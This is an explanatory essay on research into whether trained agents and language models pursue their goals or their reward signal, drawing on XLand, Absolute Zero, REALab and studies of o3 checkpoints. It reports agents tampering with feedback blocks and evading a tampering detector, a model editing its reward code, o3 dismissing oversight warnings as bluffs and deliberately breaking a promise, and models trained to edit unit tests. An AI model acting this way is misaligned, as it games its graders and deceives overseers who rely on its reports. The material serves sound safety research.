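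An agent can earn more reward for a goal that joins two options with "or" than for either option alone. Suppose the agent can hold a sphere from step 100 until an opponent takes it at step 400, and can be near a cube only from step 400 until the episode ends at step 900. Holding the sphere earns 300 and being near the cube earns 500. If the goal is "hold the sphere or be near the cube", an agent that does one and then the other earns 800.

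The researchers built this property into the network, in a module they call goal attention. The module takes the output of the part of the network that carries memory, and uses the goal to pick out what is relevant in it. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option. From each result it predicts how much reward the agent would collect if it concentrated on that option, or on the goal as a whole, until the end of the episode. If $\hat v^{[0]}$ is the prediction for the whole goal and $\hat v^{[i]}$ the prediction for option $i$, the simplest version of the module passes on the internal state that belongs to

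$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i}\, \hat v^{[i]}$$

and the agent acts on that. An additional training penalty discourages the network from valuing the whole goal below any of its options. The trained agent mostly complied. On goals with more than one option, its estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as every option's estimate about 90 per cent of the time.

In one episode that illustrates the switching, the goal had three options, and the agent could at first see a black pyramid and an orange floor but no yellow sphere. Its estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for putting the pyramid on the orange floor, and it set out to do that. About two and a half seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for putting the pyramid near the sphere rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead. Stooke and colleagues think this hints at intentional decisions about which option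 to pursue.

Whether or not the decision was intentional, it doesn't show that the agent prefers easier goals. Both options satisfy the agent's existing goal, and the easier one earns more reward because the agent finishes sooner. A person who wants a red or a green apple and takes the nearer one hasn't lowered their standards. The designers also built the comparison between options into the network, so the agent would switch even if nothing in training had taught it to care about ease. To find a preference for easier goals, an experiment would have to offer the agent something easier that its goal doesn't already allow.

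Agents sometimes lean towards an option for reasons that have little to do with reward. In one test, an agent's goal was to place either of two spheres on a floor, while a second agent's goal was to get one of those spheres onto a different floor. Both spheres were the same distance from the target. Agents with more training more often chose the sphere that the second agent didn't need, although this didn't necessarily earn them more reward on that task. The 13 versions of the agent in this test came from different points in training and had never trained against each other, so the habit must have come from other tasks. An experiment that let agents choose goals would have to account for habits like this one before concluding that an agent wanted the goal it chose.

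### An internal signal that the goal is met

An agent that valued satisfying its goals as such would need to represent that its goal was met, whatever the goal was. The evidence that XLand agents track their success comes from a map of the network's internal activity. Stooke and colleagues recorded this activity over 30,000 episodes and used it to train a Kohonen network, which places similar patterns of activity close together on a flat disc. They then checked whether states with some property, such as the agent holding an object, clustered in one part of the disc.

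States in which the goal held clustered. The clustering remained when the researchers counted only states in which the network had also correctly predicted every statement in the option that was true at the time. But in the three modules they examined, they found no sign that the network represented the truth of all the statements in a goal, including those in options it wasn't pursuing. The agent seems to track whether the option it is pursuing holds, and not to evaluate the whole formula.

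The same pattern recurred across different goals. When the agent that had built a ramp out of a slab saw a way up to its target, its internal activity looked much as it had at the end of the episode with the pyramid and the sphere. The researchers describe the agent as being in a "content" state. But an agent that wanted what each goal described, rather than goal satisfaction as such, would also need such a signal to know when to stop. Part of the signal also has a simpler source, because the designers also trained the network to predict whether the statements in its goal were true.

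In one episode, the agent had to place a black and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute until, apparently by luck, they satisfied the goal. It then looked at them and stopped shuffling, yet Stooke and colleagues say that, judging by its internal state and value estimate, it was "clearly not content". If the agent were pursuing the signal of contentment, it should have gone on shuffling. One episode can't settle this, and the researchers only read the agent's internal activity without changing it. A stronger test would switch the signal on artificially while the goal was unmet and see whether the agent stopped working.

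### When the task-setter earns reward for success

XLand agents did not choose the goals they trained on. A separate program proposed tasks and tested both the agent and a player acting at random on each one for ten episodes. It kept a task only if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Under one example setting from Stooke and colleagues, the program would reject any task on which the agent scored more than 450 of a possible 900 points in any of its ten episodes.

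Other systems train an agent to set the tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trace this idea to work by Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer, and to research on automatic goal generation in 2018. OpenAI used a version called asymmetric self-play to train robots in 2021. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, explains that in this method the solver earns reward for solving the task and the proposer earns reward when the solver fails.

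Rewarding the proposer for the solver's failures discourages it from setting trivial tasks. Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. A proposer rewarded with $s$ does best by setting tasks that the solver always completes, and trivial tasks are the easiest way to do that. This happened in *SPELL* (2025), a system in which a language model writes and answers questions about long documents. Without a mechanism to raise the difficulty and a record of earlier questions, the questioner kept asking similar, trivial questions about the same document because this maximised the answering model's success rate.

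A proposer that earns $1 - s$ has the opposite problem, since it does best by setting impossible tasks. Designers therefore add a condition. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so tasks that the solver always or never solves earn nothing. If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the three rules compare as follows.

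| Successes in 8 attempts | Reward for success, $s$ | Reward for failure, $1-s$ | Absolute Zero's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule seems to favour tasks that are only just possible, but a proposer that aims for a single success in eight will often get none. If the solver succeeds on each attempt with probability $q$, the proposer's expected reward over $n$ attempts is

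$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-q) - (1-q)^{n}$$

With eight attempts, this reaches its maximum of 0.65 when $q$ is about 0.26, so the most rewarding task is one the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

### How Absolute Zero works

In Absolute Zero, one language model plays both roles. Each task starts from a short computer program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver sees two of these and must work out the third, or it sees several inputs and outputs with a short message and must write the program.

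The model proposes each task after seeing some of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. For most tasks it writes a program and an input. The system runs the program to find the correct output, and rejects the program if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different outputs when run twice. The same model then tries to solve the task, and the system checks its answers by running code. The training algorithm updates the model on both its proposals and its attempts at solving them. The method starts from a single program, which returns its input unchanged, and uses no human-written tasks. It raised one seven-billion-parameter model's average score across coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4.

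Because the same model sets and solves the tasks, one might expect it to set easy ones and collect the reward for solving them. If the two roles are weighted equally, the total reward on a task of middling difficulty is $(1-s) + s = 1$. The total on a trivial task is also 1, since the proposer earns 0 and the solver earns 1. The system also penalizes wrong answers, which makes the total higher for easy tasks. A model that cared about its total reward would therefore have no reason to set hard tasks.

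However, the training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task instead of using that total. It reinforces writing a task only according to what the proposer earned for it. Training therefore weakens any tendency to set easy tasks, even if the model would benefit from them later as the solver. If the model did value satisfying its goals and expected to face its own tasks, training would discourage it from setting easy ones, which is the behaviour that would reveal that value.

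The reward for difficulty had a fairly small effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer to write tasks, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier examples shown to the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8. A proposer that isn't trained on its choice of tasks also isn't pushed towards trivial ones.

The researchers did see one kind of shortcut. To make tasks harder over time, they sometimes required the model to write a new program $f$ that used earlier programs $g$ as components. The model often wrote a program that returned $g(x)$, which met the requirement but added no difficulty, so it was specification gaming by the model as task-setter. Zhao and colleagues suggest running the code to detect such cases and penalising them, but they dropped composite programs instead.

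Another of their experiments shows why making a task easier can sometimes increase the proposer's reward. The model often wrote comments explaining its code, and some of its programs contained variables that gave away the answer. Performance dropped when the researchers removed either the comments or these variables. They suggest that the comments worked as hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Since the proposer gets no reward for a task that is never solved, a hint that raises the success rate from zero to a quarter brings it a large reward.

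### Other ways to exploit a difficulty reward

A proposer can score well under a rule like Absolute Zero's by setting tasks the solver can't learn from. For example, a program could scramble its input through a calculation too long for the solver to follow, then return the remainder after dividing by four. The program is deterministic, but the solver can only guess, so it is right about a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.65, almost exactly the maximum, and it would stay there however long the solver trained.

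*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses this weakness in general terms. A task-setter has a dominant strategy if it can produce a question that the solver answers correctly with the probability that earns the setter the most, no matter what the solver does. The solver then can't improve on the task, and learning eventually stops. The paper proposes limiting how well the setter learns its best strategy. A setter with only shallow training can still produce varied and useful challenges.

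Other systems patch the reward in different places:

- In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the task-setter earns the negative of the solver's average score. A penalty for straying too far from the original language model stops it from writing meaningless strings that no solver could answer well.
- The proposer in *G-Zero* (2026) writes a question with a hint, and earns more the more the hint changes the other model's answer. Since a long hint could shift the answer just by being long, the designers subtract a penalty that grows once a hint passes a length of 200, and a further penalty for near-duplicate questions.
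- *KnowRL* (2025) rewards agreement in a model's judgements of whether it can do a task. Its models drifted towards tasks that were too simple or too complex, since both made agreement more likely. The designers now filter out tasks with telltale keywords, such as "video", and tasks with implausible wording.

The KnowRL result helps separate ease from reward. The models drifted towards both simple and impossible tasks, because an obviously impossible task produces as much agreement as an obviously easy one. A general liking for easy tasks would have made them drift only towards simple ones. Across these systems, the task-setter shifts towards whatever tasks its reward favours, whether trivial, impossible, unlearnable or merely wordy. *CompassPlay* (2026) calls $1-s$ a common difficulty reward and proposes to reward the proposer for where its tasks move the solver.

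None of this shows whether a goal-conditioned agent wants easy goals. A proposer that learns to set trivial questions has learned what earned it reward, just as a solver learns which answers are correct. To reveal a want that training hadn't directly instilled, researchers would train an agent only on goals that someone else chose, then let it choose its next goal without rewarding the choice. Ideally the easy and hard goals would be equally familiar, so that the agent couldn't just pick whichever most resembled its past successes.

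### Agents that can move their own feedback

In most simulations, an agent's actions cannot affect the reward signal. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from DeepMind, describes a simulated three-dimensional world where they can, because the training signal has to pass through objects that the agent can push around.

The main object is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents a number. To report that the agent has earned 1 point, the system moves the second block to the matching position, and the learning algorithm reads the distance. If the agent knocks the second block, the reading is wrong until the system next moves that block. If the agent moves the first block, which is the reference point, every later reading is wrong. The researchers judge the agent by its true score, which it never sees.

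Formally, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$, the system works out the true feedback $D_{t+1}$, and the agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

where $c$ is a corruption function that depends on the state of the world. Tampering means acting so that $\tilde D$ and $D$ differ. Kumar and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish in a principled way between an agent that tampers and one that carelessly bumps into the blocks, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

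Corrupted feedback is a form of evaluator tampering, but the researchers also consider a form of goal tampering. In their running example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings might steer the user towards addictive games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy. They argue that the blocks can represent this too, because the learner can't distinguish a change to the function that produces the feedback from a change to its output at every step, as long as the readings are identical.

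### Tampering rates and what lowered them

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in this world. In the main task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

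| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure feedback, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

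The agent with secure feedback gained nothing by touching the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidents. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them to new positions, ignoring the apples. Its observed rewards were about 300 times as large as the secure agent's. Its tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, compared with less than 3 for the other agents.

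The researchers trained a neural network as the detector. In tests on a standard agent that it hadn't been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended the episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 per cent. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

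The approval agents learned from a rating of how good each action was overall, including its later consequences, instead of from the points just earned. Each agent tried to maximise only the next rating, so it had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. It still tampered when the blocks were within reach. In one episode the agent gathered apples until it came to a block, threw the block to get a high reading, and then went back to the task.

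### Separating the action from the question

Decoupled approval removes the remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks for a rating of the other, and the algorithm updates the policy using only that rating.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating it receives at that step. It currently does each half the time. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so training strengthens tampering. The decoupled agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering raises the average rating of both actions by 5. Working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training strengthens working.

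Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true rating of the queried action $k$, and $c_{s'}$ is the amount that the corruption adds in the next state, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

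The last factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out on average. The two expectations in the last term separate only because the agent draws the performed action and the queried one independently. The Q-learning version also needs a correction because the agent queries some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the tampering rate was 19 per cent instead of 12.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If the agent could rewrite the evaluator so that only questions about tampering got the extra 10, tampering would average 5 and working would stay at 1, so training would again favour tampering. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break the assumption. They also assume that whoever gives the ratings can foresee an action's consequences. In the experiments, the ratings came from a network that had already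 learned the task with secure feedback.

These results support the incentive analysis of Everitt and colleagues for agents that learn from observed reward. They are weaker evidence of what the agents wanted. The algorithm computed each update from the corrupted readings, so the agent practised moving the blocks, and was rewarded for it, over roughly 100 million steps or more. An agent with a habit of carrying blocks and an agent that wanted a high reading would both move them.

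One of the REALab agents was closer to being able to make its goal easier. It learned by imitation. The blocks showed it which action a skilled demonstrator would take, and its training rewarded it for matching that action. It could have fixed the blocks in place so that the displayed action never changed, which would have made the demonstrator trivial to imitate. Instead, it gathered apples and ignored the blocks, although it scored somewhat worse than the demonstrator. Kumar and colleagues weren't sure that its learning rule gave it any reason to tamper, so the result is weak evidence.

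The same equipment could test goal tampering directly, since a pair of blocks can hold any number, including one that specifies the goal. Researchers would first train an agent on many goals with the blocks out of reach, then stop updating the network and put the blocks within reach. If the agent moved them to get an easier goal, it could not have learned to do so by being rewarded for it. Hudson's gridworlds gave agents no such opportunity.

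### From flattery to rewriting the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar kind of generalisation in a language model. They trained the model on a series of tasks in which gaming becomes steadily more serious, to find out whether a model that learns to exploit small flaws in its training would go on to tamper with its reward.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a later paper that adapts these tasks, describes two early ones. In the first, the model reads a few sentences about a user's life and beliefs and answers a multiple-choice question about philosophy. A second model scores from 0 to 1 how much the answer panders to the user's views, and the first model succeeds if the score is at least 0.9. In the second task, the model can run commands on a computer and must search a user's files for a poetry sample for a graduate school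 application. According to the instructions, neither the user nor the model that determines the reward can see these commands.

Later in the original curriculum, the model can earn its reward by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. In the last step, it has access to the code that computes its reward. The researchers didn't train it on this step, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

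Turner cited this experiment in 2025 to support his claim about reward. By his count, the model modified its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, although the function was clearly broken. That rate is far below the 70 per cent in his test for a reward optimizer, and a model that wanted reward above all and understood its opportunity should have modified the function far more often.

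The rate doesn't show that the model had no such want, since it may seldom have noticed the opportunity or may have avoided tampering because of other training. The few cases that occurred also matter for safety, because they suggest that rewarding a model for flattery can very occasionally lead to much more serious behavior.

The contrast with REALab is large, and practice probably explains much of it. The standard REALab agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes after training had rewarded it for doing so, whereas the language model had practised only milder forms of gaming. If goal tampering works the same way, an agent that never had the chance to edit its goal in training might rarely do so at the first opportunity, whatever it wanted, and could then learn to do it quickly if the edits increased its reward. Language models can do some of this learning without further training. *Honesty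 to Subterfuge* found that feedback within a conversation can lead otherwise honest models to exploit their reward.

Editing the reward code is evaluator tampering. So is marking an unfinished checklist item as done, because it falsifies the record used to judge the work. Deleting the item, or rewording it to describe what the model has already done, is harder to classify, because it would change the goal itself if the checklist defines the task. It is similarly unclear whether real coding agents that edit their tests are tampering with the evaluator or changing the goal. To find out whether a model that reworded items was pursuing a high score or a satisfied list, experimenters could have the scorer keep the original list and tell the model that the scorer has it, as in the lever test described earlier.

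## Tests that set a language model's instruction against its scorer

The lever test needs an agent that can change its own goal. A simpler kind of test leaves the goal alone and makes the instruction and the scorer disagree. The experimenters ask a language model for one thing, lead it to believe that a grader rewards something else, and see which it follows. A model that values satisfying its goals as such would follow the instruction, but so would a model that cares about what each instruction asks for, so the test can't tell them apart. If a model follows the grader instead, that is evidence against both explanations.

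### An even number or an odd one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, describes a minimal test of this kind. The prompt asks for an even number, but a field beside the request suggests that odd numbers earn reward. The researchers tried this on three versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Two were copies saved early and late in the reinforcement learning that builds capabilities, known as checkpoints. The third was the released model, which had also gone through safety training.

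The late checkpoint followed the hint most often, and the released model followed it least often. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, but the late checkpoint still followed the hint more often than the other two models when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

A model might follow such a hint only because it is conspicuous, so the researchers renamed the field to check. The model followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", and did so more often as training went on, but not when it was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". So the model was responding to what the field meant, though a habit triggered by words like "score" would produce the same pattern. Such a habit fits less well with another variant, in which the researchers wrote the hint in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The late checkpoint decoded the whole program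 in its reasoning and then did what the hint rewarded.

A more basic problem with the test is that the hint and the instruction are both in the prompt, so a model that wants to meet its goal input, whatever that is, might take the hint as part of the goal. The researchers tried to remove this ambiguity by adding that following the hint would be misaligned, and then by stating more and more emphatically that they didn't want it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. The goal input in those cases was plainly to give an even number, so those cases are the best evidence in this environment that the model wanted the score.

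The threat of being caught didn't reliably stop the model from following the hint either. The researchers added a field stating what percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model was somewhat sensitive to this number, but it sometimes followed the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught. In another variant, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that violated the instructions. The late checkpoint sometimes convinced itself that this was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

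A model that can dismiss a warning in the prompt as a bluff can also doubt the hint about reward. The post acknowledges that telling a model that odd numbers lead to shutdown doesn't guarantee that it will act as if this were true. The environment therefore mostly measures which interpretation of a strange prompt the model favors, and how that preference changes with training.

### Why the belief should not be in the prompt

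Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have tried to get around this problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example like the one above, with odd and even swapped. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be whatever scores the model in training or in a test, or a monitor that watches it in use.

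On this definition, one can measure reward-seeking by changing the model's belief about the grader and seeing how much its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues had two reasons for not stating the belief in the prompt. The beliefs are false and often odd, for instance that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop, so a model would probably not believe them if it read them there. A capable model might also recognise the conflict as a test and do whatever it thinks the experimenters want.

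The researchers still ran the prompt version, giving models short programming tasks with a note that the grader preferred one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed to follow the grader's. With the note in the user's message, the gap in the grader's favour over users rose from 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, but the gap over leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the note in the other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. In five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint was ahead on two and they tied on the fifth.

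The method worked on models that the researchers had explicitly told whom to please, but it was sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. With GPT-5.5, a later, safety-trained OpenAI model, the two gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 points. A one-line prefix suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug changed them to −9 and −5. In some transcripts, the late o3 checkpoint worked out which style the grader preferred, guessed that the experimenters were testing whether it would put leadership first, and chose leadership's style.

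Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompt-based tests can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by how much they seek reward. This weakens the evidence from the toy environment that following the grader increased during training, because that environment also puts the conflict in the prompt.

### Teaching the belief with invented documents

The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of documents from an invented world in which some claim is true, then continued training the model under study on them, much as its developers first trained it on ordinary text. One document is the transcript of a company meeting at which executives explain why OpenAI requires double quotation marks in all code. Another is a script for a code-review video in which an engineer tells colleagues that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions,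 a compact way of building lists in Python. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then just copy that behavior.

The first attempt used documents to teach a model one party's preference at a time, but it failed to show whose preferences the model was trying to satisfy. The researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required list comprehensions, the model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote list comprehensions. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever party the documents described. Similarly, a model that starts using a style it believes the grader rewards may be doing so only because it infers that users like the style too.

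The solution was to make the two parties disagree. Take a feature of the model's code, such as list comprehensions, and its opposite, such as ordinary loops. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers the feature and that another party prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is

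$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Each term is the logit of a share. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative $\Delta$ means that it sides with the other party. The logit keeps features comparable when a model already uses one of them almost always or almost never. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as 0.41, while a rise from 89 to 99 per cent counts as 2.5 because there is less room to increase.

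The four parties were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The three pairs of code features were list comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping when something goes wrong. Each copy of a model trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each of two parties.

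### Models whose aims the researchers knew

Before testing o3, the researchers checked whether the measure would identify the party a model really tries to please. They made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was meant to please the grader, one users, and one OpenAI's leadership. For each, they put the original model in a simulated workplace where the parties wanted incompatible things, and told it to serve the chosen party. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing this party looked like its own aim, and trained the model on the results. When asked directly whom it tried to please, the grader organism named the grader 99 per cent of the time.

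On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three organisms. For list comprehensions, the grader organism's gap over users was 81 points. On three other kinds of coding task, the measure was still right for the grader and leadership organisms, but the user organism appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and training had to work against that. The user organism had moved towards users on all four kinds of task compared with the original model.

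The failure makes it harder to judge whether a model values its instructions, because it affects the kind of model that might. A model that mostly tries to please its users can look mildly grader-seeking on this measure, so changes between versions of a model are more informative than any single gap.

### Four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities stage of o3's training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of a pair of parties, a feature and a direction, and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. Four were the tasks from the organism tests. The other ten placed a small programming task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor. In these, the researchers looked only at coding style, not whether the model behaved well.

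Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whichever party the grader was up against (estimated probability of an increase 1.000 in each case). Gaps between other parties changed much less, although the one between users and European law probably grew a little (probability 0.98). This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any party that its documents described.

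The probabilities are less decisive than they look because they account for noise in sampling the model's answers but not for differences between training runs. All the checkpoints come from a single run, and each rate comes from one finetuned copy. When the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model on slightly different selections of the same documents, the rates ranged only from 82 to 88 per cent, but the selections overlapped by more than 80 per cent. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on the moral dilemmas the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank.

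The most serious rival explanation is that the later checkpoints were just better at recalling the documents. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, the early checkpoint mentioned what it had learned about the parties in about 1 per cent and the late one in about 11 per cent. To control for this, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 whenever the grader was involved. But this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers on each added task.

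What a model recalls may depend on what it wants. The organism trained to please leadership correctly stated which option European law favoured only 27 per cent of the time when its training documents set the law against leadership. When the researchers trained it on the same documents about the law alone, it answered correctly every time. So the late checkpoint may have thought of the grader more often because it cared more about it, but the recall data alone can't establish that.

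The other rival explanations had less support. The gap grew among answers of similar length, and it grew whether the researchers compared logits or plain percentages. The early and late checkpoints gave similar ratings of how realistic the documents were, though the late one was slightly more sceptical of all the parties. One untested explanation is that a better programmer may think of a grader more readily than of a company executive when writing code, because graders have more to do with code. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

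### Breaking a promise

Coding style is convenient to measure because little depends on it. In a further experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing the task. It had to write code using a tool that required special permission. The supervisor would grant permission only if the model promised never to use the tool, so the model could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

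The researchers taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They taught another copy the same two preferences, but swapped between the grader and the leadership. The table compares how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition, with what three simple motives predict.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
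|---|---|---|
| A model that wants a high score | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| A model that wants what its developer wants | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| A model that wants the coding task done, whoever approves | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Early checkpoint | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| Late checkpoint | 87% broken | 9% broken |

The late checkpoint fits the first row well. Its behaviour depended almost entirely on what it had learned the grader rewarded, and it went against what it had learned about its developer in both conditions. The early checkpoint showed a much weaker effect in the same direction, with a difference of 16 points compared with 78 for the late checkpoint (about 0.75 and 4.2 on the logit scale).

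The third row matters most for whether a model values satisfying its instructions. Such a model might see the promise as an obstacle to its goal and break it, or see it as part of the goal and keep it. Either way, learning what the grader rewards shouldn't change what it does. Before the extra training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the first condition, which fits a model that wants the task done and one that wants the score equally well. The drop to 9 per cent after the training favours the second explanation.

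In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It considered reporting honestly that it couldn't do the task, but concluded that the grader would run unit tests and fail it. It then decided to make the promise and break it, and called this deception in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it is clear, and others are much harder to follow.

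In a second test of honesty, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. Again, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on its belief about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

The promise experiment doesn't rule out that the model was trying to serve the user. The documents described a conflict between the grader and leadership but didn't mention what users want, so such a model could have inferred that the user agreed with the grader, just as the leadership organism inferred that its leaders agreed with European law. In the coding-style experiments, the researchers addressed this by also setting the grader directly against users, but they didn't do so for honesty.

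### Models that had learned to cheat on tests

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had rewarded the models for passing unit tests on programming problems by any means, and both learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had learned only this trick or a wider tendency to please graders.

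After the same training on documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preference for list comprehensions or loops much more than the original did, with an average gap of 86 percentage points on short Python tasks compared with 33. Against users alone, the gap rose from 29 to 83. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, from an average of 2 points to 15. This agrees with Redwood Research's impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the training less, although documents about OpenAI's leadership were also a poor fit for another company's model.

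The documents contained nothing about editing tests, and a habit of editing tests gives a model no reason to prefer list comprehensions. The result is therefore hard to explain as separate habits, and it supports the idea that training can strengthen a general drive that shows up in unrelated choices. But the original gpt-oss-120b already had a sizeable gap, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency.

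The researchers also checked that training on the documents hadn't erased the cheating, by giving the models problems that included a test no honest solution could pass. The cheating gpt-oss-120b still got this test to pass in 39 per cent of attempts, against 16 per cent for the original. It now did so mostly by writing a special case into its solution rather than by editing the test file.

### What siding with the grader implies

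The coding-style results are weaker evidence against valuing satisfaction than the size of the gaps suggests. If a user asks for a function that picks out names beginning with A, a loop and a list comprehension both satisfy the request, so a model that valued only satisfying its instruction would be indifferent between them. A model that picks the grader's style shows that it cares about the grader, but it doesn't give up the instruction to please the grader. Its choice conflicts with the instruction only to the extent that the user's general preferences are part of what the instruction means.

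In the number tests, the model has to give up the instruction to satisfy the grader, but these tests rely on the prompt to tell it what the grader rewards. The promise experiment avoids that problem, and in it the model's choice to finish the task depended on what it believed about the grader. None of these results is conclusive, but together they make it unlikely that the late o3 checkpoint mainly valued satisfying its instructions, at least on tasks like these. They favour the view that it valued getting a good score from whatever graded it.

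This doesn't make it a reward optimizer by Turner's test, which also requires a model to try to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise experiment, a model could only do what it thought the grader liked. On prompt-based evaluations meant to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in only 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, and reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent. A mixture of motives seems at least as likely as a single one.

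The mixture may also change with the setting. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, rather than of the model in general. A model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles those it saw in training. They chose coding because developers train models heavily on it and because unit tests make the grading obvious. Most of their tasks were short.

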